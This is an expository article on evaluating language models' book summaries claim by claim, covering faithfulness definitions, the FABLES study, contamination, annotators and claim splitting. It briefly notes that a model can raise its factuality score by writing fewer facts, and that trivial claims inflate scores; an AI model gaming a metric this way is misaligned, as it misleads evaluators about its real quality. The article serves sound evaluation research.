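# Checking language models' summaries of books claim by claim

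## What it means for a book to support a summary

Claim-by-claim checking tests whether a summary is true to its source text. The checker splits the summary into atomic claims, short statements that each make sense alone, and compares every claim with the text. A claim is correct if the text supports it, contradicted if the text conflicts with it, and absent if the text gives no basis for it. The summary's score is the share of its claims that are correct.

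The method is most useful where few people can judge a summary by eye. This is often true of novels, which take many hours to read but which a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, can summarize in minutes. In the most detailed application to whole books, *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), readers labeled 3,158 claims about 26 books. Stronger models have since replaced the ones that wrote those summaries, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the procedure does not depend on which model is used, and it is still needed. *LongNovel* (2026), a set of test cases for detecting errors in summaries of novels, starts from the observation that being able to process longer inputs does not in itself stop a model from hallucinating, or producing content that the source does not support.

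### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if the source, here the full text of the book, supports it. The working definition comes from *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of summaries of science-fiction stories, and *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) adopted it in its guidelines for judging long summaries. Under this definition, a statement is an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail it. The source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. For example, a book that says a character was born in 1900 and died in 1950 entails that the character did not live to 60, even if it never states an age.

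A detail in a summary can be true even if the source doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a BBC article on the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary dated the election to 2016. The date was right, but nothing in the article supported it, so the detail was factual but unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary, though they noted that researchers disagreed about this. In their data, over 90% of the material that models brought in from outside the article was wrong, which is a practical reason for caution.

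The events in fiction usually exist only in the text, so there are no outside facts to check them against. Outside facts can still slip into a summary, such as the ending of a film version or a book's place in a series. According to one claim in FABLES, the novel *Wildfire* is the first in its series. The annotator (the person who labels the claims) replied that the book does not give its place in the series, and that it is the second. A faithful summary of a memoir repeats the memoirist's mistakes, so the book can support a claim that is false.

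Recent papers disagree on how much inference to allow. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), whose instructions were written for excerpts from novels, counts reasonable conclusions and clearly implied information as faithful. *Averaging Bias* (2026) is stricter. It requires the source to directly support or trivially entail every factual claim in a sentence, and any doubt counts against the sentence. The lenient rule suits fiction better because novelists often leave motives unstated, and the strict rule would reject many inferences that a careful reader rightly makes.

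### A worked example

Suppose a summary of an invented novel contains this sentence: "Blaming herself for her brother's drowning, the ferry pilot Mara leaves the island in 1931 and settles in Boston." Decomposition splits the sentence into five claims. Each claim must make sense without the rest of the summary, so decontextualization replaces the pronouns with Mara's name.

| Atomic claim | What the novel contains | Label |
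|---|---|---|
| Mara is a ferry pilot. | Mara steers the ferry in the opening chapter. | Correct |
| Mara's brother drowns. | Fishermen see him go under in chapter 6. | Correct |
| Mara blames herself for her brother's drowning. | She never admits it, but she gives up the wheel and cannot face his widow. | Correct, by implication |
| Mara leaves the island in 1931. | Her steamer ticket bears the date 1934. | Contradicted |
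| Mara settles in Boston. | The last page leaves her at sea, with no word of where she is going. | Absent |

Krishna and colleagues write the score as an average. Each unit gets 1 if it is faithful and 0 if not, so this sentence scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.6, or 60%. Under the strict rule, the third claim would also fail, and the score would drop to 40% with no change in the book or the summary. A single verdict on the whole sentence would be "unfaithful" under either rule, the same as for a sentence with five false claims.

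The fourth claim also shows why some schemes add a label for partial support. Mara does leave the island; only the year is wrong.

### Precision, recall and F1

The 60% is a measure of precision, the share of the summary's claims that are correct. Recall is the share of what should be in the summary that is there. A summary that said only "Mara is a ferry pilot" would have perfect precision and almost no recall. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) warn in *FActScore*, a similar check for biographies, that a model can raise its score this way, by writing fewer facts.

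The same measures apply to a verifier, which is a language model or trained classifier that labels claims in place of a person. For example, a verifier might check 100 claims, 10 of which are unfaithful, and flag 8 claims, 6 of them correctly.

- Precision is 6/8 = 75%.
- Recall is 6/10 = 60%, because the verifier missed four unfaithful claims.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

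F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A verifier that flagged only one claim, correctly, would have 100% precision and 10% recall. Its F1 would be 18%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%.

The F1 score also depends on which label it describes. If 90 of 100 claims are faithful, a verifier that labels all 100 faithful would have an F1 of 0.95 on the faithful label (precision 90%, recall 100%) and zero on the unfaithful one. Most claims in book summaries are faithful, so Kim and colleagues report the two scores separately.

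### Why books are a hard case

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a study of the coherence of book summaries, defines a text as book-length if it exceeds 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. That is roughly 75,000 English words. The books in FABLES averaged 121,000 tokens. The people who wrote summaries for Wang and colleagues needed 20 to 40 minutes to read a story of 3,000 to 6,000 words. At that pace, about 150 words a minute, reading a 75,000-word novel takes more than eight hours, before any labelling. Many people already know the famous classics, but models have probably been trained on both those books and their study guides.

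Evidence for or against a claim about a book is also harder to find. Min and colleagues examined 30 biographical facts that Wikipedia did not support, and a single Wikipedia sentence was enough to refute 13 of them. A novel may contain no single sentence that settles a claim about it. One FABLES annotator could have quoted 20 or 30 passages for a broad claim, and another said that the only accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book. The label "absent" is especially hard to justify, because it is a claim about every page.

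Fiction also presents events out of order, hints at things and sometimes deliberately misleads the reader. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to judge summaries of their own unpublished short stories, 25 in all and none longer than 9,900 tokens. The models that wrote the summaries, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, are now outdated. Each made faithfulness errors in more than half of its summaries, even though the stories were less than a tenth of the length of a book. The models had particular trouble with subtext and unreliable narrators.

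An unreliable narrator is a problem for the checker as well as the summarizer. Suppose a narrator says in chapter 2 that he was at home on the night of a fire, and chapter 30 reveals that he set it. A sentence in chapter 2 supports the claim "the narrator was at home on the night of the fire", but the claim is false. Min and colleagues assume a source whose parts do not conflict, and they caution that their method may not suit writing that involves deliberate deception. For a novel, then, "the source supports the claim" has to mean that the book as a whole supports it, and only a checker who knows how the book ends can apply that standard.

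### How models summarize a book

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In 2023 GPT-4's window held about 8,000 tokens, a small fraction of a novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had already found a way around this limit in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a model to summarize short passages, then to summarize the summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book. They were interested more broadly in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on tasks that take people too long to check. A person could quickly judge a higher-level summary by comparing it with the lower-level ones, without having read the book, but may never notice a mistake made in the first summaries.

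Chang and colleagues turned the scheme into a set of prompts that needs no special training, under the name hierarchical merging. The version in FABLES works like this:

1. Cut the book into chunks that end at a sentence boundary.
2. Prompt the model to summarize each chunk separately.
3. Merge neighbouring summaries in pairs, with earlier merged summaries as added context.
4. Repeat the merging until one summary remains.

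Chang and colleagues merge as many neighbouring summaries at a time as fit in the window. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the average FABLES book yields about 60 chunk summaries. Merging these in pairs would take six rounds of rewriting, leaving 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. With chunks of 100,000 tokens, the same book needs two chunk summaries and one merge.

A different technique, incremental updating, carries one running summary through the book and revises it after each chunk. Chang and colleagues had annotators compare 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries. The annotators preferred the incremental summary for detail in 83 pairs, but the hierarchical one for structure in 59. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) lists a third option, summarizing the book in one go, for models whose context window can hold all of it. This option has become widely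 practical as context windows have grown towards millions of tokens.

How a model summarizes a book affects where errors can arise. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes a late chunk without the full text of the earlier chapters. Chang and colleagues expected this to hurt most in stories with several viewpoints or a nonlinear timeline. When merging, the model works only from summaries, so it cannot correct a misreading by checking the text. Summarizing the book in a single pass avoids both problems, but the model must keep track of the whole book at once.

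### From content units to claims about novels

Scoring a summary piece by piece predates language models of this kind. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduced the Pyramid method, which takes several people's summaries of the same news stories and marks the content they share, in units no bigger than a clause. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. All four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing included the accusation against two Libyans, so that unit had a weight of 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991, so that unit had a weight of 3. A new summary scores well if it contains units with high weights. The method therefore measures whether a summary includes what people tend to include. It doesn't compare the summary with the source, so a mistake shared by all four writers would have the highest weight.

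Krishna and colleagues used units of about the same size to judge faithfulness. They cut summary sentences at conjunctions and punctuation and had annotators judge each piece against the source. Scores given this way varied less between annotators than ratings of whole summaries did. They had first surveyed 162 papers, published between June 2018 and September 2022, that tested systems on long summaries (150 words or more on average). Of these papers, 101 had no human evaluation and another 17 had it only for short summaries, which together make up 73%. Of the other 44, 37 collected judgments of the whole summary at once, 12 reported how far annotators agreed, and 2 released their raw annotations. Before 2023, then, published claims that a system wrote good long summaries were seldom based on detailed human checks.

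FActScore appeared in the same year, and two of its researchers, Kalpesh Krishna and Mohit Iyyer, had also worked on LongEval. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people, broke the answers into "atomic facts" (single pieces of information), and checked these against Wikipedia. Sentences from the ChatGPT of the time contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. Its overall score, the average share of facts that Wikipedia supported, was 58%. Min and colleagues chose biographies because the facts in them are specific and open to little dispute, and Wikipedia because it is reasonably consistent with itself, but novels have neither advantage.

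Chang and colleagues had annotators mark confusing passages in summaries of books without consulting the books themselves. They left faithfulness for later because the books were so long. Kim and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, took up the question in FABLES. They combined hierarchical merging with atomic claims, and gave the labelling to people who had already read the books for pleasure.

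## Choosing the books, the summaries and the annotators

In FABLES, the choice of books depended on the choice of annotators. Kim and colleagues used Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to recruit 14 native English speakers who said they had read at least one English-language book from 2023 or 2024. They then bought electronic copies of 26 books that these readers listed. The books ranged in length from about 50,000 to 244,000 tokens.

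Five models summarized the books in February 2024, producing 130 summaries that averaged 594 tokens. GPT-4 split these into 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary. For each book, one annotator labelled the claims from all five summaries with the book's full text open.

The corpus includes novels from 2020 (*Sorrow and Bliss*) and 2022 (*Flawless*) and a nonfiction account of a shipwreck (*The Wager*), so its usual description as new fiction is not quite accurate.

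### When the model already knows the book

Kim and colleagues wanted new books to avoid contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. A model trained on a famous novel can write a correct summary partly from memory, and its score will then overstate how well it would summarize an unfamiliar book. A verifier already familiar with the book has the same advantage.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written from memory with summaries written from the full text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 25 classics, five times each way. The same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. With 25 pairs per book, scores could range from −25 (the full-text summary was always judged more complete) to 25 (the summary from memory always was). The full-text summaries did better on average,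 but for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory did better in many of the combinations of summarizer and judge.

The judges assessed completeness, so the experiment does not measure faithfulness. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were also unfinished, which made them easy to beat. Even so, a good summary of a classic is weak evidence that the model used the text. Fu and colleagues withheld the title and told the models to ignore what they knew of the book, but such instructions don't solve the problem because nobody can tell from a summary whether a model complied.

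### New books, and why 2023 is no longer new

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, recruited readers in the same way for NoCha, a set of true and false claims about 67 books, 63 of them from 2023 or 2024. Those dates gave reasonable protection against the models of early 2024 having trained on the books, but they give almost none in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, came out in February 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, according to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), so its training data could include any book from 2023 or 2024, along with reviews of it.

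Books published after a model's training cutoff may also be in its training data, because the cutoff usually describes the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and developers can add later material afterwards. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* therefore treats anything public before a model's release as a contamination risk. By that standard, a study of a model released in November 2026 needs books published after that release. Few people will have read such new books, but some of the readers whom Karpinska and colleagues hired had advance copies from publishers, so they could work on books not yet on sale.

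A late publication date lowers the risk that a model already knows a book, but doesn't remove it. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on newly published text, notes that publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete and that models may have seen other copies of the same content. A novel may have appeared earlier as a web serial, and a sequel shares its characters with books the model may know.

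Nonfiction is more exposed to contamination than fiction, because a new book can retell old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined four claims from the last quarter of 2025 that showed strong signs of contamination in all six models tested. The claims were new, but the models could judge them from information that was public before their cutoffs. A new history of a famous shipwreck has the same problem, so new fiction is the better choice.

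Any set of new books also becomes dated, and Karpinska and colleagues accept that theirs needs constant updating. Each update makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, unless researchers run the older models again on the new books.

### Obscure, unpublished and public-domain texts

Little-known texts are another option. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) took 32 stories from two Reddit forums where people post their own fiction, and had three models summarize each one. They reasoned that nobody was likely to have summarized such obscure stories elsewhere. But the stories were online, and a developer could have collected them for training. The stories also averaged only 767 words, so they do not test memory for distant chapters.

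Unpublished work is safer because models are less likely to have trained on it. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah and colleagues accepted only stories that the writers had never put online, and checked the stories using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction. The stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6 on a small Llama 2 model, while the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* scored 1.3. The team used this model as a stand-in for GPT-4 and Claude, for which they could not calculate perplexity. They also asked the companies not to train on the stories or store them for long, since the test itself could otherwise put a manuscript into the next model's training data.

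Public-domain books are free and easy to share, but they are likely to be in models' training data. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) used 479 of them and tested for memorization. The test gave three models pairs of claims, one true and one false, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both claims correctly. Guessing would give 25%. The models scored between 33% and 51% with the book in the prompt, and all three scored zero with only the title and author. Pham and colleagues concluded that memorization did not affect performance.

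That conclusion is too strong. A score of zero is well below chance, so the models may have given the same answer to both claims in every pair, or given no usable answer. They were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models can usually memorize more. Karpinska and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to such closed-book tests. A model that cannot answer from memory may still have trained on the book, and that training may help when it is given the text.

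A closed-book test can therefore show that a book is unsuitable, but not that it is suitable. The natural version for summaries is to ask the model to summarize a book given only its title and author, as *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) did for 150 public-domain novels. Annotators can then label the summary's claims in the usual way. If 70% are correct without the text, a score of 90% with the text is weak evidence of how well the model reads.

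Changing the names is a weaker remedy. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) replaced the names of characters and places to disguise its stories. But when Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels with altered names, it identified both the original novels and the changes. New names would also confuse annotators who remember the old ones.

### Hiring people who have read the book

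Hiring existing readers means that nobody has to pay for reading time, and these readers already know how the book ends.

One drawback is that the readers' tastes determine the corpus. Of the 26 books in FABLES, 12 carry a romance label, and another 8 are mysteries or thrillers. The mix of genres can affect results. Karpinska and colleagues had six commercial models verify claims, and the models judged 56% of claim pairs correctly for historical fiction, 47% for contemporary fiction and 39% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy. Summarizing is a different task, but invented worlds may well make it harder too. Researchers who want their results to generalize should set genre quotas before recruiting readers.

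A second reader of the same recent book is also hard to find. Kim and colleagues hired a second reader for only two of their 26 books, so nobody checked the annotator's interpretation for the other 24. Annotators can also differ in strictness, which makes scores for different books hard to compare. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same person judged all five summaries of a book.

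Finally, the method relies on the annotators' memory. The FABLES guidelines required annotators to read the book closely before they began, but did not require them to reread it. They could search the text by keyword, which is much more useful for checking a name than a motive. Researchers had to trust that the annotators had read the book. A few questions about the middle chapters would be a quick way to check, and it would also help to record when each person finished the book. One NoCha volunteer read a book specially for the task and judged the claims straight afterwards, which avoids the memory problem but adds the reading time back to the work.

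Other studies did not have to search for readers. The stories in STORYSUMM were short enough for three hired annotators to read all of them, though the choice of hiring platform mattered a great deal. The writers in *Reading Subtext* knew their own stories better than anyone, but a writer may also see things in a story that are not in the text. The team accepted at most five stories per writer so that no one person would dominate the results.

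### Preparing the text

Besides the story, an e-book may include a dedication, acknowledgements, a biography of the author and a sample of the next novel. Kim and colleagues left all of this in when they converted their e-books to plain text, and it appeared in summaries by four of the five models.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Claims per summary | Summaries affected by front or back matter |
|---|---|---|---|
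| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 23.2 | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 26.2 | 19% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 21.7 | 23% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 27.5 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 22.9 | 0% |

Mixtral's summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* ends with the author thanking her agents, editors and cover designer. Another summary changed a character's name from Charlie to Clair, a name no one in the story has. A third described themes of the digital age in a book not set in the modern world. Kim and colleagues traced the last error to the author's social media accounts, which appear on the book's final pages.

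Splitting the text into chunks made this problem worse, because the last chunk of a book sometimes contained only this extra material. The model then had to summarize it as if it were part of the story. Claude 3 Opus invented nothing in such cases, but for two books it refused to merge the chunk summaries because they did not fit together. Kim and colleagues preferred refusals to invented content, though the refusals left them with 24 usable books for that model.

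The simplest solution is to remove the extra material, as Pham and colleagues did. Someone should check the cuts by hand, because prologues and epilogues belong to the story. In Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, even the foreword and the index are part of the fiction. Hicke and colleagues also deleted illustration markers, moved footnotes into the right chapter files and checked the chapter divisions.

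The annotators need the same file as the model. Otherwise, one version of the book could support a claim about the author's agent while the other doesn't mention it. A study of how a product handles ordinary e-books has good reason to leave everything in, but it should count these errors separately.

### Copyright and refusals

Copyright limits what a study can share. Kim and colleagues released the summaries, claims, labels, comments and quoted evidence, along with a list of the books to buy, but not the books themselves. Anyone who wants to recheck a label has to buy the book and convert it, and may end up with a slightly different text. Hicke and colleagues chose public-domain novels partly so that they could publish the full texts.

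Another drawback of releasing the labels is that developers may train later models on them. FABLES is no longer a fair test of a verifier that was trained on its labels. Karpinska and colleagues withheld most of NoCha for this reason and because of copyright, and planned to release only a sample based on classics. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even test sets with restricted access can reach training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's output.

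Models may also refuse a text. In NoCha, two Gemini 1.5 models gave no label in about 48% of cases, probably because of copyright filters. Claude 2.1 refused two of the 25 stories in *Reading Subtext*, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery. If a model skips the difficult books, its average may rise. A fair comparison uses only the books that every model summarized, with the refusals reported alongside.

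### Making the summaries comparable

Summaries need a length limit. When Hicke and colleagues let nine models write as many paragraphs as needed, average length ranged from 225 to 1,257 tokens. FABLES had roughly one claim for every 24 tokens of summary. At that rate, a summary of the shortest average length would contain about 9 claims and one of the longest about 51. One false claim would lower the short summary's accuracy by 11 percentage points and the long one's by 2, though the long summary has many more claims that could be false.

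Chang and colleagues, whose prompts FABLES reused, set an approximate word count. Models do not follow such targets exactly. In *Reading Subtext*, Claude 2.1 averaged 373 words and GPT-4 averaged 502 when asked for about 400. A study should report the actual lengths and rerun any summary that is far off the target.

The effect of chunk size is harder to interpret because FABLES varied it along with the model. Claude 3 Opus ranked first and also had the largest chunks, so its lead may be due partly to the model and partly to the chunk size, and the data cannot separate the two. A study that compares models should use the same chunk size for all of them or, now that many models can read a whole novel, give each the full text in one pass. To compare chunk sizes, a study should use a single model.

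A single summary may also be better or worse than the model's usual output. FABLES had one summary per model for each book, whereas Fu and colleagues generated five under each condition. Labelling five summaries instead of one takes five times as much work, so a compromise is to generate several summaries for only a few books and see how much the scores vary.

The order of the summaries matters because annotators refresh their memory of the book as they work, and later get tired. Kim and colleagues randomized the order, but with only 26 books, one model can still come first more often than another by chance. Rotating the order would prevent that. Annotators should also not know which model wrote each summary. In FABLES, the files were labeled with numbers from 1 to 5 instead of model names.

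### Checklist

- List the models first, with their exact versions and release dates, and look for fiction that appeared after the newest release.
- Ask each model for a summary from the title and author alone. Drop any book on which it does well.
- Set genre quotas, then recruit readers and test their knowledge of the book.
- Find a second reader for as many books as possible, and record when each reader finished.
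- Remove front and back matter, check the result by hand, and give models and annotators the same file.
- Fix the target length, the prompt and the chunk size. Save all the settings.
- Generate repeat summaries for a few books.
- Log refusals, and compare models on the books they all completed.
- Hide the model names and rotate the order of the summaries.
- Decide before labelling starts what to publish and what to keep private for later tests.

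## Splitting a summary into atomic claims

The FABLES annotators judged the claims GPT-4 extracted from each summary, so any mistake GPT-4 made in splitting a summary would look like a mistake by the model that wrote the summary. Any detail GPT-4 dropped would not be checked. The claims therefore need a separate check against the summary rather than the book.

### What the FABLES prompt asks for

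In their prompt, Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 that a person would verify each claim against the book. They then gave it these instructions:

- Make each claim understandable without the rest of the summary, with names in place of pronouns.
- Keep the relevant time, place and cause "whenever possible".
- Try to keep each claim to two sentences at most.
- Separate the claims with a hyphen and a space.

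GPT-4 received the whole summary at once, so it could match a pronoun to a name several sentences back. It received no worked examples.

These instructions conflict. A claim that includes a time, a place and a cause has at least three details that could be wrong, so it is hardly atomic. The two-sentence limit also allows a claim to be longer than the sentence it came from. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the meaning of "atomic" a long-running point of contention and proposes four properties. An atomic claim cannot be divided further without losing meaning, contains enough information to avoid ambiguity, can be verified, and does not depend on the surrounding text. The first and last of these often conflict, because the context that lets a claim stand alone also gives it more parts.

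### The "Divine Rivals" example

*Divine Rivals*, by Rebecca Ross, is a fantasy romance about two journalists in a war between gods. Claude 3 Opus summarized it in 14 sentences, which GPT-4 turned into 22 claims. The first three rows below cover the opening of the summary, and the last row comes from the middle.

| Summary | Claims | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, "an aspiring writer", works at the Oath Gazette and competes with "her rival" Roman for a columnist position. | 1. Iris works at the Oath Gazette. 2. Iris competes with Roman for the position. | "Aspiring writer" and "rival" are gone. |
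| Iris's brother Forest "is fighting in a war" between two gods. | 3. Forest "is involved in a war" between them. | The verb is weaker. |
| Iris has not heard from Forest in months and decides to become a war correspondent "to find him". | 4. Iris makes this decision "after not hearing from her brother", with no purpose given. | A purpose has become a sequence of events. |
| Roman arrives, and he and Iris fall in love and marry just before an attack. | 11. Roman arrives, and he and Iris fall in love. 12. They marry just before the attack. | Claim 11 joins an arrival and a romance. |

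*(Claims shortened, except for the words in quotation marks.)*

The change in claim 4 matters most because GPT-4 left out Iris's reason for going to the front, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep causes. If the novel gave a different reason, the summary would be wrong but the claim would still be correct. Near the end of the summary, the god Dacre decides to save the dying Roman after "sensing his strong spirit". Claims 20 and 21 include the decision and Dacre's plan for Roman, but they also leave out the reason.

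Claim 11 has the opposite problem. If Roman does arrive but the two were already in love, half of the claim is right, and the annotator needs a label for partial support. Splitting the claim in two would have avoided this.

GPT-4 also added a word to the summary's statement that Iris and Roman exchange letters without realizing that they are writing to each other. In claim 6, they do not "initially" realize it. Later, the summary says that Roman knew who Iris was while he was writing to her, so the extra word hides a tension within the summary and makes the claim easier to support.

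### Fragments, loose pronouns and hidden identities

Claim 17 from Mixtral's summary of the same novel reads, in full, "Dacre, the god of the Underlings." This noun phrase asserts nothing, so an annotator cannot sensibly call it correct or incorrect. The separator probably caused the problem. Claims are separated by a hyphen and a space, which also appear in the summary where the town prepares to fight "an unknown enemy - Dacre, the god of the Underlings". The split also removed the enemy's name from claim 16, which now contains only the statement that the town is preparing to fight an unknown enemy.

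Other claims are complete sentences but cannot be understood on their own. In the list for GPT-4 Turbo's summary, one claim begins "Their relationship evolves" and another begins "This revelation comes after". Both make sense to someone reading the list in order, but not to a verifier that receives one claim at a time.

Replacing pronouns with names can also make a claim misleading when characters hide who they are. In GPT-4's summary of *Divine Rivals*, Iris types letters intended for her brother, Forest, and Roman receives them anonymously. The corresponding claim is that Iris uses the typewriter "to send letters to Roman Kitt". This is right about who gets the letters, but it suggests that Iris knows. Careful annotators who agree about what happens in the book might still disagree about whether to accept the claim. A better version would be "Iris sends letters intended for Forest, and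 Roman receives them without telling her who he is".

Formatting failures are easier to prevent. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for splitting sentences into claims, puts each claim on its own line, which avoids the hyphen problem. A program that cannot read the model's output as a valid list can also prompt the model again, and *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) allows up to three retries. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead treats the unsplit text as a single claim, which loses no content but leaves a large claim to judge.

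### Precision and recall of the splitting

The precision of a splitter is the share of its claims that the summary supports. Its recall is the share of the summary's content that the claims cover.

Kim and colleagues checked precision on a random sample of 100 claims and traced all of them to the summaries, with nothing extra or incorrect. A sample of 100 with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, or roughly 95 of the 3,158 claims.

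Claim 3 in Mixtral's list shows how such an error can arise. The summary says that Iris is striving to become a renowned journalist and to uncover the truth about the war. It attributes her ambition to love for her brother and a wish to understand why he joined up. The claim says instead that her desire to uncover the truth drives her ambition. If an annotator rejected that motive, Mixtral's score would fall because of a link GPT-4 made.

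To measure recall, Kim and colleagues compared 20 summaries, containing 371 sentences, with the 450 claims GPT-4 had extracted from them. The claims left out 14 of the sentences (3.8%). Of these, 12 were generic, such as a remark that the narrative "unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters", and the other two gave minor details. GPT-4 also dropped a few parts of sentences. For example, one summary said that a woman's village misunderstood her healing abilities, but the claims did not mention this.

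Counting whole sentences overstates recall. Every sentence in the Claude 3 Opus summary of *Divine Rivals* has at least one matching claim, so its recall by sentence is 100%, even though the claims omit the purpose, the reason and other details. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that recall was hard to calculate because it depends on whether the unit is a sentence, a clause or a word.

Some of the lost details are also more specific than the sample suggests. Mixtral's summary mentions a theft of emergency supply kits and the distracted behavior of a character called Keegan, but no claim does. It also describes how Iris and Forest disagreed about the war, with Iris wanting to highlight the soldiers' bravery and Forest wanting to expose the goddess Enva's manipulation of young people. The claims include only that the two had differing views. A summarizer is most likely to get specific statements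 like these wrong, so a splitter that drops them and keeps the general ones will tend to raise the score.

Kim and colleagues found that none of the gaps in the 20 summaries led annotators to complain about omissions, chronology or factual errors. This is some evidence that the missing content was unimportant to the plot. But the annotators judged the claims, so they could not object to a false statement that GPT-4 had left out of them.

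Checks in other fields give similar results. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims from 15 model-written texts, including biographies. They found only one claim that was not true to the text and three that were missing. The most common fault was failing to stand alone, which affected 13 claims. In *ReqGenX* (2026), a study of software requirements, unsupported statements made up less than 3% of the output for most combinations of model and dataset, but splitting does not preserve everything in a document, according to the paper. Current models, then, seldom invent claims when splitting a text, so lost content deserves more attention than invented content.

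### How to check a claim list

Someone who has not read the book can check the splitting, since this requires only the summary. They should finish before the annotators start.

1. Compare each claim with the summary. Correct or remove anything that the summary does not support.
2. Go through the summary and mark the words that the claims cover. In *The Warrant Gap*, the prompt requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in some claim, which makes a good list to check against. For fiction, add motives and causes.
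3. Read the claims in random order. Rewrite any that have no verb or contain a pronoun without a name.
4. Merge claims that repeat each other.
5. Keep the original list and a record of the changes, so that others can see how much the splitter got wrong.

The checker must not correct the summary while splitting it. If the summary gives a character the wrong name, the claim should too, so the splitter should not see the book. In *Averaging Bias*, the model that split the sentences had no access to the source, so that it would only identify what each sentence said. A splitter that knew the story could silently correct the errors the study was meant to count.

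For a first pass, *DecMetrics* (2025) offers automatic scores for whether the claims cover the text, are supported by it, and are distinct from one another. None of these scores directly measures whether a claim is small enough, so that has to be decided separately.

### How finely to split

FABLES has about 1.2 claims per summary sentence (450 / 371). FActScore-style splitting is much finer. *Averaging Bias* used the FActScore prompt with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and got 4.72 claims per sentence on TofuEval (4,903 sentences) and 5.03 on MSumBench (5,367 sentences), two collections of summaries. The sentences and the splitting models differ from those in FABLES, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. At 4.7 claims per sentence, the 371 sentences that Kim and colleagues examined would have produced about 1,740 claims instead of 450, with nearly four times as many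 labels to assign.

The choice also affects the score, as with the invented sentence about the ferry pilot: "Blaming herself for her brother's drowning, the ferry pilot Mara leaves the island in 1931 and settles in Boston." In the novel she leaves in 1934, and the book never says where she settles.

| Splitting | Claims | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Blaming herself for her brother's drowning, the ferry pilot Mara leaves the island in 1931. / Mara settles in Boston. | 0 of 2 | 0% |
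| Medium | Mara is a ferry pilot. / Mara's brother drowns. / Mara blames herself for her brother's drowning. / Mara leaves the island in 1931. / Mara settles in Boston. | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Fine | The medium claims, with "Mara leaves the island" separated from "Mara's departure is in 1931", plus "Mara has a brother". | 5 of 7 | 71% |

The sentence has the same two errors each time, but the number of correct claims around them changes. If a list of *n* claims has *c* correct ones, adding *t* obvious truths changes the score from *c*/*n* to (*c* + *t*)/(*n* + *t*), which is higher unless the score was already 100%. For example, a summary with 3 errors in 24 claims scores 87.5%, but if a finer splitter adds 24 obvious truths, it scores 94%.

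Trivial claims do occur in practice. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), people rated the output of several splitters without knowing which one had produced it. The paper reports trivial claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Even the coarse FABLES lists include easy claims, such as that Iris Winnow is the main character of *Divine Rivals*.

#### What finer splitting gains

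Finer splitting shows where an error is. One TofuEval sentence refers to Resolution 20-0386, but the number in the source is 21-0386. The source supports everything else in the sentence, and human annotators had labelled the whole sentence faithful. The mistake is much harder to miss when the number is in its own claim.

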